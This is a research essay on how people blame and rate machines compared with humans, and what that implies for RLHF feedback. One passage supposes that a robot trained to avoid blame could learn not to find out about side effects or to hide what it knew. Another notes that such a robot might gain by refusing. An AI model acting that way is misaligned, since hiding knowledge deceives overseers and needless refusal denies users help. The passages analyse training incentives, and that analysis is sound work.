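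This calculation leaves out the option of not using the fertilizer. People would probably blame Jarvis very little for leaving it in the shed, though Stuart and Kneer never asked them. If a robot got 1 point of blame for refusing, it would do better to refuse than to take any of these risks. The perverse incentive would then affect only a robot choosing between two risky actions.

The developer could also remove the incentive by penalizing harm directly. If the robot lost c points for each harmful outcome in addition to the blame, its expected loss would be 4 − p + cp. This loss rises with the risk whenever c is more than 1, so a fairly small penalty would make the robot choose the safer action again.

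The inverse outcome effect can influence what a robot learns only if people judge the robot after they know what happened. Raters in ordinary RLHF judge responses without knowing the outcome, so the warning applies better to an AI agent that gets feedback on the results of its tasks than to a chatbot whose raters see only its text.

The experiment also suggests a stronger incentive that Stuart and Kneer don't spell out. People blamed Jarvis far less when it hadn't known about the pollution, so a robot trained to avoid blame could learn not to find out about side effects, or to hide that it knew. Judgments of humans would create the same incentive, since people excused the employee and the company for ignorance too, so blame can be a poor training signal even when people apply it equally to humans and machines.

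### How good is the evidence for the warning?

The inverse outcome effect comes from a single story, and the evidence for it is weak. The difference in blame for the robot between harm and no harm had a p-value of 0.047 when Jarvis knew about the pollution, just under the usual threshold, and 0.078 when it didn't. With about 45 people per robot group, the first result implies a difference of about d = 0.42, with a confidence interval running from almost zero to twice that. The interaction between agent and outcome, which measures whether the outcome affected blame differently for the robot than for the others, was statistically clearer but explained only 4 percent of the variation.

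The result also depends on asking about blame, because judgments of wrongness barely differed overall between the employee, the company and the robot. A developer who asked people how wrong the robot's action was, rather than how much blame it deserved, would get much the same feedback as for a person's action. In the published version, Stuart and Kneer emphasize this similarity more than the exception to it. They conclude that people were broadly willing to attribute wrongness, blame and a guilty state of mind to all three agents to similar extents.

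In a follow-up with robots only, Kneer and Stuart gave 347 people another version of the fertilizer story, in which Jarvis knew of a 20 percent chance of pollution and used the fertilizer anyway. Half of the versions ended in serious illness and half in no harm. The outcome made no significant difference to how much people blamed the robot (p = 0.418). With about 170 people reading each ending, the experiment would very probably have detected an effect of d = 0.42. The wording may be partly responsible, since participants rated Jarvis's blame "for using the new fertilizer", which directs attention to the decision rather than the outcome.

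In other settings, harm increases blame for a machine. Lima and colleagues told participants about a hospital whose AI wrongly classified an emergency patient as non-critical. After an eight-hour wait, the patient either got medication or died without proper care. In two studies, with 406 and 538 participants, people blamed the AI more when the patient died. The effect was small, with the outcome explaining 2 percent of the variation in blame in the first study and 4 percent in the second. Hong's participants also blamed the self-driving car more when the accident was more severe. A robot that learned from blame in these settings would learn to avoid harm.

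This might be partly because the robot in the fertilizer story can know in advance that it is polluting the water, whereas the hospital's AI makes a mistake. But the robot also tended to get less blame after harm when it didn't know about the pollution, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation. For now, the inverse outcome effect looks more like a possible quirk of one experiment than a general feature of how people blame machines.

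### Whether people think a machine can deserve blame

If neither discrimination nor death changes blame for a machine very much, something else must explain why people disagree about it so widely. Lima and colleagues first tested whether people assign blame differently when the AI explains itself, because some scholars hope that explanations will make it easier to hold humans responsible. A non-discriminatory explanation had no effect on blame for the AI, its developer or its user.

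They then tried to vary how autonomous the AI seemed by telling some participants that it had learned which patients to prioritize without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how autonomous people thought it was and had no significant effect on blame. People seem to already have firm ideas about what an AI is, and one sentence in a story does little to change them.

Those ideas were the best predictor of blame. The researchers sorted participants' written explanations into categories and compared them with their blame ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. People who pointed to the machine's own part in the decision gave it about 1.8 points more blame than those who didn't. Those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine gave it about 1.4 points less, and those who stressed that humans had programmed it gave it about 1 point less. A statistical model with these categories explained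 44 percent of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 3 percent without them.

The size of that difference is a little misleading. Participants wrote their explanations to justify their ratings, so someone who had just given the AI no blame would naturally write that machines can't be blamed. The explanations may sometimes restate the rating rather than give the reason for it.

Even so, as in the mine experiments, people who reject the idea of blaming a machine can pull down its average. In this analysis, 174 of the 993 people rejected the idea, and they gave the AI almost no blame. If they had given it none, and everyone else had given it the same 4 points they would give a human, the machine's average would be about 3.3. An experimenter would report that people blame machines less than humans, although more than four-fifths of the participants had blamed the two equally.

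### From one AI to all of them

The studies so far asked about the machine that did the harm. Manoli and colleagues asked whether people also change their minds about other machines. In their story, an office assistant deliberately downloads malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and disrupts its coworkers' work. In a neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and does its job. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to do bad things, such as breaking the law. These ratings measure expectations of future wrongdoing rather than blame.

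In a first experiment with about 720 people, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. Its misconduct made people expect worse of chatbot assistants in general (up from 2.7 to 3.9 points) and of human assistants in general (up from 2.7 to 3.5). The two increases did not differ significantly.

In a second experiment, 684 people read about an assistant named Ezal and answered questions about all AIs and all humans. After reading about misconduct by Ezal the AI, people expected more wrongdoing from AIs in general, with the average rising from 2.5 to 3.6. When Ezal was a human, the misconduct barely affected people's view of humans, which went from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues describe this as a double standard. They also cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues on government welfare programs, in which people generalized from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than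 from one person's failure to other people.

The researchers suspect that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied. It may also be that people have known humans all their lives, so one more bad one barely changes their view, while a story about an AI is a larger part of what they know about AI. The second experiment also changed several things at once, including the name, the breadth of the groups and having everyone rate both groups, so it's unclear why the human's misconduct stopped affecting ratings of other humans.

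The phrase "double standard" also overstates how harsh people were toward AIs. Even after reading about the AI's misconduct, they expected less wrongdoing from AIs in general than from humans in general (3.6 points versus 4.15). They also thought the misbehaving AI was less likely than the misbehaving human to do other bad things (5.2 versus 5.6).

A rater works through many answers in a row, so a bad one early in the day could make them warier of every answer after it, including answers from a different model. If they become warier mainly of answers that carry some risk, such as instructions for replacing a light switch, one model's mistake could make another model more cautious.

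## Why do people judge machines differently, and is it a mistake?

The main explanations are that people see less of a mind in a machine than in a person, so they care more about what it caused and less about what it intended. They also don't excuse it for acting under strain, and they often doubt that it is competent or can explain itself. None of this is a mistake in itself. A rater who doubts a machine's competence may be right, and a rater who wants machines to follow a different rule from humans may be accurately reporting that preference.

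### How much of a mind people see

Psychologists often divide a perceived mind into agency, the ability to plan and act, and experience, the ability to feel things such as pain or guilt. People usually see machines as having moderate agency and very little experience. If that is why people judge machines differently, we would expect them to judge a machine more like a human when it seems better able to plan or feel.

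Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the trolley experiments, tested this on 625 people from the UK in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*. Participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines that combined high or low agency with high or low experience. Everyone then rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each of nine actions by Alice was. These included unknowingly digging up a grave, giving women smaller raises, and injuring a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a falling tree.

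The researchers used these ratings to estimate how much harm and intention contribute to wrongness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-fitting formulas were

human: wrongness = 0.16 + 0.20 × harm + 0.37 × intention + 0.23 × harm × intention

machine: wrongness = 0.20 + 0.33 × harm + 0.22 × intention + 0.16 × harm × intention.

For a disastrous accident (harm = 1, intention = 0), wrongness comes to 0.36 for the human and 0.53 for the machine. For a deliberate act that harms nobody (harm = 0, intention = 1), the figures are 0.53 for the human and 0.42 for the machine. So the accident is more wrong than the deliberate act if a machine is responsible, but less wrong if a human is. Hidalgo and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in their book *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), after more than 80 randomized experiments. They argued that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans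 more by intentions.

The gap between judgments of machines and humans shrank when the machine seemed better able to plan and act. The same accident scored 0.58 for a machine with low agency, 0.41 for one with high agency, and 0.36 for a human. Describing the machine as able to feel had no consistent effect.

This helps explain some results that seemed contradictory. A car crash is usually an accident with a bad outcome, and in such cases the formulas predict that people will judge the machine's action as more wrong. Hong's participants did blame a self-driving car more than a human driver. Discrimination and theft seem more deliberate, especially when a human is responsible, and in those cases people mostly reacted more strongly to the human. The match is loose because the formulas predict judgments of wrongness, while many of those studies measured blame.

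Harm and intention together explained 51 percent of the variation in how wrong people thought the human's actions were, but only 27 percent for the machines. When people judge a machine, they must also be relying on something else or disagreeing more with one another. Participants supplied the harm ratings themselves, so someone who had already decided that an action was wrong may have rated it as more harmful for that reason.

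Stuart and Kneer's fertilizer experiment doesn't fit the idea that people judge machines by outcomes, since its participants cared a lot about what the robot knew and didn't blame it more when harm occurred. But they had read that the robot could make its own decisions, and in Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo's experiment, people judged that kind of machine most like a human.

If raters weigh harm in the same way, knowing that a machine wrote an answer would lower their ratings of risky answers most. In the formulas, the machine's disadvantage for an unintended result is 0.04 when there is no harm and 0.17 when the harm is severe, a difference that could change which answer a rater picks. However, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo asked people about actions with known results, while a rater has to guess what an answer will lead to.

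Making an AI seem to have a mind can also make people blame it more. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, told 163 people about an AI that had done something wrong, such as putting high-status staff first in line for COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, owned a dog and loved *Star Wars*. These details raised ratings of the AI's mind only from 2.3 to 3.0 and raised blame by about two-thirds of a point, both on seven-point scales.

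The evidence that a humanlike AI takes blame away from the company behind it is weaker. In that experiment, participants rated each party separately, and blame for the company didn't fall. It did fall in another experiment with 101 people, but those participants had to divide 100 percent of the responsibility among the parties, so any extra share for the AI had to come from someone else. The AI's gain and the company's loss were also statistically borderline. Joo's one-tailed tests gave p-values of 0.04 and 0.045, and two-tailed tests would give about 0.08 and 0.09.

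It is also unclear which part of a perceived mind matters. In Joo's survey of 180 people, blame for the AI rose more with its perceived ability to feel than with its perceived agency, or ability to plan. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo found that only agency mattered, but they were explaining judgments of wrongness rather than blame. Joo's experiments can't separate the effects of the two perceived abilities because they raised both at once.

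### Excuses for people under strain

The repairman in the mine story has very little time to decide whether to kill a man. Even people who think he should divert the train may forgive him for not doing it, but they may feel no such sympathy for a robot.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, summarize thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues that support this explanation. People held humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-style dilemmas but blamed humans less for failing to act. If people thought robots had a stronger duty to act, they should have said so when asked what each agent ought to do. They mostly didn't, so the difference probably comes from something that affects blame but not norms, and sympathy is a good candidate. On this account, people in the two-country chute experiment thought inaction was equally wrong for both agents but blamed the human about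 10 points less out of sympathy for the ordeal.

The pattern doesn't prove that sympathy is the cause. An experiment that varied how agonizing the decision was for the human would test that more directly.

If the explanation is right, people apply the same standard to humans and robots. They excuse anyone who acts under great strain, and the robot isn't under strain. Denying a machine an excuse that does apply to it would be harder to justify. Suppose a user asks how to replace a light switch without mentioning that the house has unusual wiring. Ignorance would be a fair excuse for a human adviser who gave the standard instructions, and for a chatbot that did the same.

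Sympathy should matter less to a rater than to someone assigning blame. If a machine wrote both answers, neither gets the allowance that a tired or frightened person would get, so the lack of sympathy won't favor either answer.

### Doubts about competence

People may also judge machines differently for more practical reasons. In eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total, people approved less of a decision to withdraw life support when an AI doctor made it than when a human doctor did. The gap remained when the AI only recommended the decision. It disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support, and in cases of active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator because the patient had demanded it.

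So participants may have objected specifically to an AI doctor deciding that a life should end. They didn't object to all of its decisions, or even to all those that ended a life, and when a patient demands to die, the patient has already made that decision.

Part of the gap came from people's beliefs that the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself. Doubts about competence could also explain why the gap vanished when treatment continued. Continuing treatment can be a mistake too, but a hospital can stop it later, while it can't bring a patient back. Anyone unsure of a machine's judgment has good reason to worry most about its irreversible decisions.

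The light-switch rater could reason the same way. Unnecessary advice to call an electrician costs the user some money, while a mistake in the wiring instructions could kill them. A rater who thinks chatbots make more mistakes than handy neighbors do would therefore mark down the instructions but not the cautious answer. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often chatbots actually get wiring wrong.

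### When people want machines to act differently

People can also disagree about what a machine should do without being wrong about any fact. Markus Kneer, who studies the ethics of AI, uses the term "value fork" for cases where people want a machine to act on different moral values from a human in an otherwise identical situation. In the outline of his talk for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Seminar* (2025), he gives the example of someone who wants humans to obey certain moral rules in a dilemma but wants an AI to maximize the total benefit.

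Kneer sees value forks as a serious challenge for aligning AI with human values, because developers would have to choose which values to use. Value forks also undermine the assumption that judging machines differently must be a bias. If people think a machine ought to act differently from a human, feedback reflecting that view is accurate. A developer who "corrected" the feedback to match people's judgments of humans would be training the machine to do something people don't want.

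In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), Kneer and Juri Viehoff looked for value forks, including in dilemmas about scarce resources. Chen and Xie reported that people were more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than that a human should.

*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) illustrates this kind of dilemma, although it doesn't test machines. A dispatcher has one ambulance for two accidents, and both drivers will become paraplegic without treatment. At one of the accidents, a second person will also suffer a minor injury. When that injury was a bruised ankle, about half the participants wanted the dispatcher to flip a coin, which gives both drivers an equal chance. When it was the loss of a finger, about 60 percent wanted to send the ambulance where it would prevent more harm, and about a third preferred the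 coin.

Opinion is divided enough here that a modest difference in how people judge humans and machines could change the majority view. In the mine story, most people favor diverting the train, and Chen and Xie note that Kneer and Viehoff think judgments of humans and machines are unlikely to fork in such cases.

In Kneer's example, people want the AI to maximize the total benefit, but in the allocation experiments they were more willing to have it give up some benefit for fairness. A general belief that machines should be utilitarian can't explain that result. It fits better with Sundvall and colleagues' suggestion that people hold robots more strictly to whichever moral rule stands out.

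As an invented example of how a fork would affect training, suppose raters split evenly on whether a human dispatcher should flip the coin but favor the flip by 60 to 40 for an AI. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model trained on the judgments about the AI would score the coin flip about 0.4 points higher than the alternative, since ln(0.6 / 0.4) is about 0.4. A reward model trained on the judgments about the human would score the two options equally. Both models would have learned what people want a dispatcher to do, but the first would apply to an AI and the second to a human.

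Accurate feedback can still be morally wrong. Kneer separates whether machines should act differently from whether the public thinks they should, and says the answers may differ. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in a 2025 article, summarized in MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, that where reasonable people disagree about morality, RLHF neither justifies a controversial output nor makes it politically legitimate. But this objection applies just as much to feedback based on how people judge humans, so it gives no reason to prefer a single standard.

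### Reminding people who programmed the robot

People may also judge a machine differently when they think about who designed it. Chen and Xie gave the mine story to 1,002 US adults in August 2025. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should be done. In three versions, they judged a repairman, a robot, or the same robot with an added statement that the company's engineers had programmed it. In the fourth, they judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to divert the train, and whether they should.

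| What participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman diverts the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot diverts the train | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers diverts the train | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers program the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie found no significant difference between the repairman and the robot on either question, but this doesn't rule one out. With about 250 people per version, the identical figures for permissibility are compatible with a true difference of about 8 points in either direction. They also used the phrase "toward the single miner", which removed the difference in blame in 2016 and may have hidden a difference in norms here.

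Mentioning the engineers had a clearer effect. The programmed robot got less support than the robot with no stated programmer, by 9 points on permissibility (p = 0.029) and 10 points on whether it should act (p = 0.008). Support for the engineers was also lower, by 13 points on whether they should program the robot to act (p = 0.001) and by 8 points on permissibility, though the 8-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). There is less evidence that people apply stricter norms to designers than to the repairman. Of the four comparisons with him, only the one on the permissibility of the programmed robot's action was clearly significant (p = 0.027).

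Chen and Xie offer two explanations for this effect. People may accept killing one miner as a tragic exception but dislike making it a standing rule, which is what programming does. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. In written comments, 7.6 percent of those who judged the plain robot said mainly that robots lack moral agency or something similar, compared with 12.4 percent of those who judged the programmed robot. Among those who judged the engineers, the share was only 5.6 percent, even though the engineers got the least support for diverting the train. Objections to delegation don't seem to explain that result, so the standing rule looks more plausible. The comments are only rough evidence, since a language model sorted them into categories.

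The experiment separates three sets of norms that a machine could be trained to follow: those people apply to a human in its situation, to the machine itself, and to its designers. Chen and Xie warn that if a machine follows the norms for machines, people could find it inappropriate once they learn that someone deliberately programmed it that way. In this dilemma, though, a developer who followed the majority would make the robot divert the train under any of the three. The choice of norms would matter more where opinion is closely divided.

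People's answers also depend on exactly what they are asked. Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said it should be done. Perhaps they thought it was the best available choice but still violated the rule against killing. Similarly, a developer who asks whether an answer is acceptable could get different results from one who asks which answer the model should give.

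### Should machines have their own standard?

The best argument for holding machines to a separate standard is based on scale. Suppose one in every 100,000 people who follow some wiring instructions gets a serious shock. A neighbor who helps ten people will almost certainly never hurt anyone, while a chatbot that helps ten million will hurt about a hundred. The higher number of injuries isn't by itself a reason for the chatbot to be more careful, because it also saves millions of people an electrician's bill, and its ratio of benefit to harm is the same as the neighbor's.

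Scale matters when a machine repeats the same mistake. An error in a widely used model can reach many people before anyone corrects it, whereas neighbors make different mistakes and notice some of each other's.

Predictability is another reason to expect more of a machine. The repairman has to decide on the spot, but as Chen and Xie point out, programmers have time, resources and foresight. If designers can work out in advance what a machine will do in an emergency, people can reasonably hold the decision to a higher standard than one made in a panic.

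People also can't usefully punish a machine. Fear of blame makes people more careful, whereas developers have to build caution into a machine beforehand. The philosopher John Danaher calls it a "retribution gap" when people want to punish someone for harm that a machine caused but can't find a suitable target, though victims may still be able to hold the company responsible. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each judged 12 of 100 uses of AI. Five qualities together predicted very accurately how acceptable people found each use: its risk, benefit, dishonesty and unnaturalness, and whether it reduced accountability. People therefore seem to consider accountability relevant, but this doesn't settle how cautious a machine should be.

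The best argument against separate standards is that the person affected is in the same position whether a human or a machine acted. Wiring instructions are just as useful and as dangerous from a machine as from a human. If a stricter standard for machines leads a chatbot to withhold good instructions, the user loses help that a knowledgeable neighbor would have given. A more lenient standard can be worse. People react less strongly when an AI discriminates than when a human does, even though the rejected applicant loses the same job.

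Someone who wants a single standard can also accept most of the reasons for treating machines differently, because those reasons apply to humans too. They can say that anyone who advises millions of strangers should take more care than someone who advises a neighbor, and that anyone with months to plan should do better than someone with seconds. Someone who writes a home-repair manual also advises strangers whose wiring they can't see, and any mistake they make appears in every copy. So if a rater would accept the light-switch instructions in a manual but not from an equally accurate chatbot, scale can't be the reason.

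*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) discusses a more demanding form of the single standard, in which developers would build machines that can tell right from wrong and bear moral duties as humans do. It doubts that this is feasible. But raters can judge a machine's answers by the same standard as a human's without deciding whether the machine is a moral agent.

The single standard is more convincing for most of what a chatbot writes, because the usual reasons for treating it differently are facts about the situation that could also apply to a human. It is less convincing for decisions such as ending life support or sentencing a criminal, where people may reasonably care who decides even if a machine would reach the same verdict.

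### Signs of an error

The fact that a rater judges humans and machines differently therefore does not by itself show that the rater has made a mistake. Some signs can help identify a mistake, but each has limits.

One possibility is that the judgment rests on a false belief about the machine. In the end-of-life experiments, doubts about the AI's competence explained part of the lower approval. If the AI were as accurate as the human doctor, that part of the difference would be a mistake. A developer could tell raters how often the model gets a type of question right and see whether their choices change. If the choices stay the same, the belief probably wasn't the reason for them, and the raters may have mentioned it only because it sounded respectable.

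Another sign of a mistake is that the rater would withdraw the judgment on reflection. A developer could show raters the same two answers under a human's name and, if their choice changes, ask whether they meant to apply different standards. A rater who sees no reason for the difference has made a mistake by their own standards, but if the rater stands by it, the difference may be a value fork. People seem open to this general approach. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* reports a survey of 1,000 people about how to choose the values of powerful AIs. The best-rated strategies included having the AI consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believes is best for society. The paper suggests that people may therefore accept AIs aligned to a process of reflection.

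Reflection isn't a neutral test, however, because the order of the comparison can affect the verdict, as it did for Scheutz and Malle's participants. A rater who sees the machine's version first might end up stricter with the human than a rater who sees the human's version first. Some raters may also change their answer just to look consistent.

A judgment is also suspect if it changes with irrelevant wording. Owning a dog has no bearing on whether an AI distributed vaccines fairly, so the extra blame that Joo produced by adding such details looks like an error. The mention of programmers in Chen and Xie's experiment is harder to assess. Most people already know that somebody programs robots, so they learned little from the reminder. But if it made them think about a policy for every runaway train instead of a single emergency, it drew their attention to something relevant. Because different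 people read each version, the experiment can't show who would have changed their minds or which version brought out people's real opinions.

Suppose a rater rejects the light-switch instructions because they think chatbots usually get wiring wrong. Someone can check that belief, and if it's false, the choice is a mistake. If the rater's reason is that the chatbot can't see the user's wiring, the belief is true, but it should count equally against a human who gives advice by text. If the rater knows all this and still thinks, after reflection, that machines shouldn't give strangers electrical advice, the preference data records their opinion correctly, whether or not the opinion is a good one.

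## Do people rate the same text lower when told a machine wrote it?

In most experiments that labeled identical text as written by a human or by an AI, people rated it slightly lower with the AI label. In a few, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A change in ratings caused only by the stated author is called a source-label effect.

These experiments resemble a rater's work more than the blame studies do, because participants judge texts rather than actions. They grew out of older research on whether people trust an algorithm's advice as much as a person's.

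### Advice from an algorithm

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment or advice to an algorithm's when the algorithm's is at least as good. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither, and then choose whose future forecasts would determine their own pay. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers think this is because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

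Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They moved further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a number from a picture and predicting which songs would be popular. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made the professionals less accurate.

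The two results may be compatible, since Dietvorst's participants became most averse to the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and Logg's participants had not seen any. Raters see a model's mistakes all day, so Dietvorst's result is more relevant to them.

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, offers another explanation. It concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. When both conditions were met, the average preference for AI was d = 0.27. Otherwise, people preferred humans by d = 0.50. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and estimating when an artist made a painting. For advice on replacing a light switch, raters could prefer either source, because they may think that a chatbot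 knows more about wiring than most people do, but also that good advice depends on the user's own house.

The aversion may be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and finds an average of d = −0.21, where a negative number means a worse response to AI. For judgments of qualities such as performance and competence, the average was −0.31 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.02 in those since 2020. People's feelings about AI also improved but remained negative, at −0.17. Rating an answer's quality is mostly a judgment of performance, so a rater today might show little aversion. However, the newest studies date from 2023, and results varied so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from −1.2 to 0.8.

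In the same data, people responded worse to AI than to a human expert (−0.27) but no differently to AI than to a non-expert (0.01). A rater might therefore mark down a chatbot's wiring instructions when comparing them with an electrician's, but not with a handy neighbor's.

It is less clear whether people become warier of AI when more is at stake. The average was −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for others, a difference that could be due to chance. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 1,191 results on customer service and found that the type of risk matters. People's negative view of automated agents was mostly weaker when the agent might do the job badly, as with financial advice, and when the customer might feel judged or embarrassed. It was mostly stronger when bystanders were watching.

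Bad wiring instructions are closest to the first type of risk, so this result suggests that raters wouldn't penalize a machine more for a risky answer. That conflicts with the formulas of Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, in which the machine's disadvantage grows with the harm from an accident. But the customers rated how competent, warm and humanlike an agent seemed, and a rater could find a chatbot competent and still reject a dangerous answer.

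### Choosing between two passages

The experiment most like a rater's task used literary passages. In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain account of the story in the same 30 styles. They then showed 556 people five pairs of passages each and asked them to choose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style, such as science fiction or Cockney dialect.

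One group saw no authors' names. Another saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". A third saw the labels swapped, so GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name. Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 AI models. The table shows how often each chose GPT-4's passage.

| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
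| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Difference between swapped and true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. True labels eliminated that preference, and swapped labels strengthened it. The researchers measure bias as the 13.7-point gap between the true-label and swapped-label results. This gap is about twice the effect of adding labels to an unlabeled pair, because swapping the labels moves the AI label from one passage to the other.

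The Bradley-Terry formula converts these percentages into score differences. Without labels, GPT-4's passages lead by ln(0.553 / 0.447), or about 0.21 points. They trail by 0.09 with true labels and lead by 0.47 with swapped labels. Labeling one passage as human and the other as AI therefore shifts the score difference by about 0.28 points toward the passage labeled human. If the light-switch instructions were labeled as AI-written and the advice to call an electrician as human-written, a shift of this size would lower the share of raters who choose the instructions from 73 percent to about 67 percent.

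The human label also named a celebrated author, so some of the shift may reflect respect for Queneau rather than bias against machines. Haverals and Martin tested this with plainer labels, but only on AI models. With a plain "human" label, the shift among people could therefore be smaller than 13.7 points.

Labels also seem to matter less when people can check something for themselves. One of the 30 styles, the lipogram, forbids the letter *e*. The translation of Queneau's version follows the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version. When it carried Queneau's name, only 6 of 33 did, so his name didn't help a passage that plainly broke the rule. The groups are too small to show that the name hurt it.

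People took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 with them. They may have used the author's name as a shortcut. If so, labels should most influence raters who are in a hurry or can't easily tell which answer is better.

### The same test on AI models

All 13 AI models favored the human label more strongly than people did. The bias was smallest in Llama 4 Maverick and largest in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Haverals and Martin ran these tests in the spring of 2025, so the results don't show how today's models would do.

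The models' bias was about as large when the labels read "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. The bias also extended beyond GPT-4's writing. In a second study, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with passages written by each of the 14. They chose the AI's passage 39.9 percent of the time with true labels and 65.7 percent with swapped labels, a gap of 25.8 points.

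The models also had to explain each choice, and their explanations often reversed along with the labels. In the Cockney pair from the first study, Queneau's version spells the accent phonetically, while GPT-4's mostly adds slang to standard English. With true labels, models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs and praised the phonetic spelling in the others. With swapped labels, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 runs, and one called the phonetic spelling "nearly incomprehensible". People's choices for this pair moved by only about 12 percentage points. Across the second study, reversing the labels changed the model's choice in about a third of 5,846 comparisons. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so these may be justifications rather than causes of the choices.

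Haverals and Martin suggest two sources for the bias. Text about AI often criticizes it, so a model trained on that text may learn to associate AI with criticism. The second possible source is RLHF, which they suggest teaches models to defer to human judgment. If RLHF is responsible, human feedback could be changing how a model judges machines, but the researchers didn't test this, which would require comparing the same model before and after RLHF. Ordinary preference data also seems unlikely to teach a model that human writing is better, because both answers in a pair normally come from a machine.

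The bias could matter when developers replace human raters with AI judges, but only if the judge can tell from the prompt who wrote the text.

### Summaries, advice and news

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI texts on ordinary tasks: rephrasing a text, summarizing a news article and writing persuasively. Without labels, raters couldn't tell the two apart. With labels, they favored text labeled "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30 percent, even when the researchers swapped the labels.

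If that score is the difference between the two labels' shares of the choices, people chose the text labeled human about 65 percent of the time and the text labeled AI about 35 percent. The equivalent split in Haverals and Martin's experiment was 57 to 43. The largest effect here therefore comes from the most chatbot-like tasks, with no famous name on the label.

Other experiments on practical writing found much less. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice for a friend facing a breakup. Half of the 100 texts came from humans and half from GPT-4. Each participant rated five texts and saw the same label on all of them, whoever had really written them. These are the average ratings of overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, from the first experiment's 641 participants:

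| Actual author | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

The actual author affected ratings more than the stated one. GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 on average, and human advice scored 3.58. GPT-4's advice labeled as AI-written still scored higher than human advice labeled as human-written. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered ratings of GPT-4's advice by 0.22 points and ratings of human advice by 0.12, and these drops did not differ significantly.

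Festor and colleagues report that the label had no significant effect on quality ratings. However, their threshold was p < 0.01, and the result, p = 0.038, would be significant at the usual 0.05. They also excluded 288 of 931 recruits for failing to recall their instructions, which included who had supposedly written the advice. They used the texts that earlier readers found most human-sounding, so answers that sound like a chatbot might have fared differently.

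A label may matter more when the reply is personal. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment by Rubin and others in which participants wrote about an emotional experience and then received a reply in a chat window. They found the reply less empathic if they believed an AI had written it. Many were willing to wait longer for a human's reply than get an AI's immediately. Anthropic's crowdworkers were in a similar position, because they rated replies to their own messages.

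Labels can also affect whether people believe a text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. About half of them saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy, but it didn't change how many supported it. The sample was nationally representative, which is rare in this research.

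The note had less effect on people who had just read a short explanation of generative AI, although the researchers had expected the explanation to increase the effect. If familiarity with AI reduces the effect, it should be weaker among raters, who work with AI every day, than among the British public in 2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

### Stories and poems

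The largest body of evidence concerns creative writing. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found that an AI label made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotional first-person poems. They suggested that people mind AI authorship when the writing seems distinctively human.

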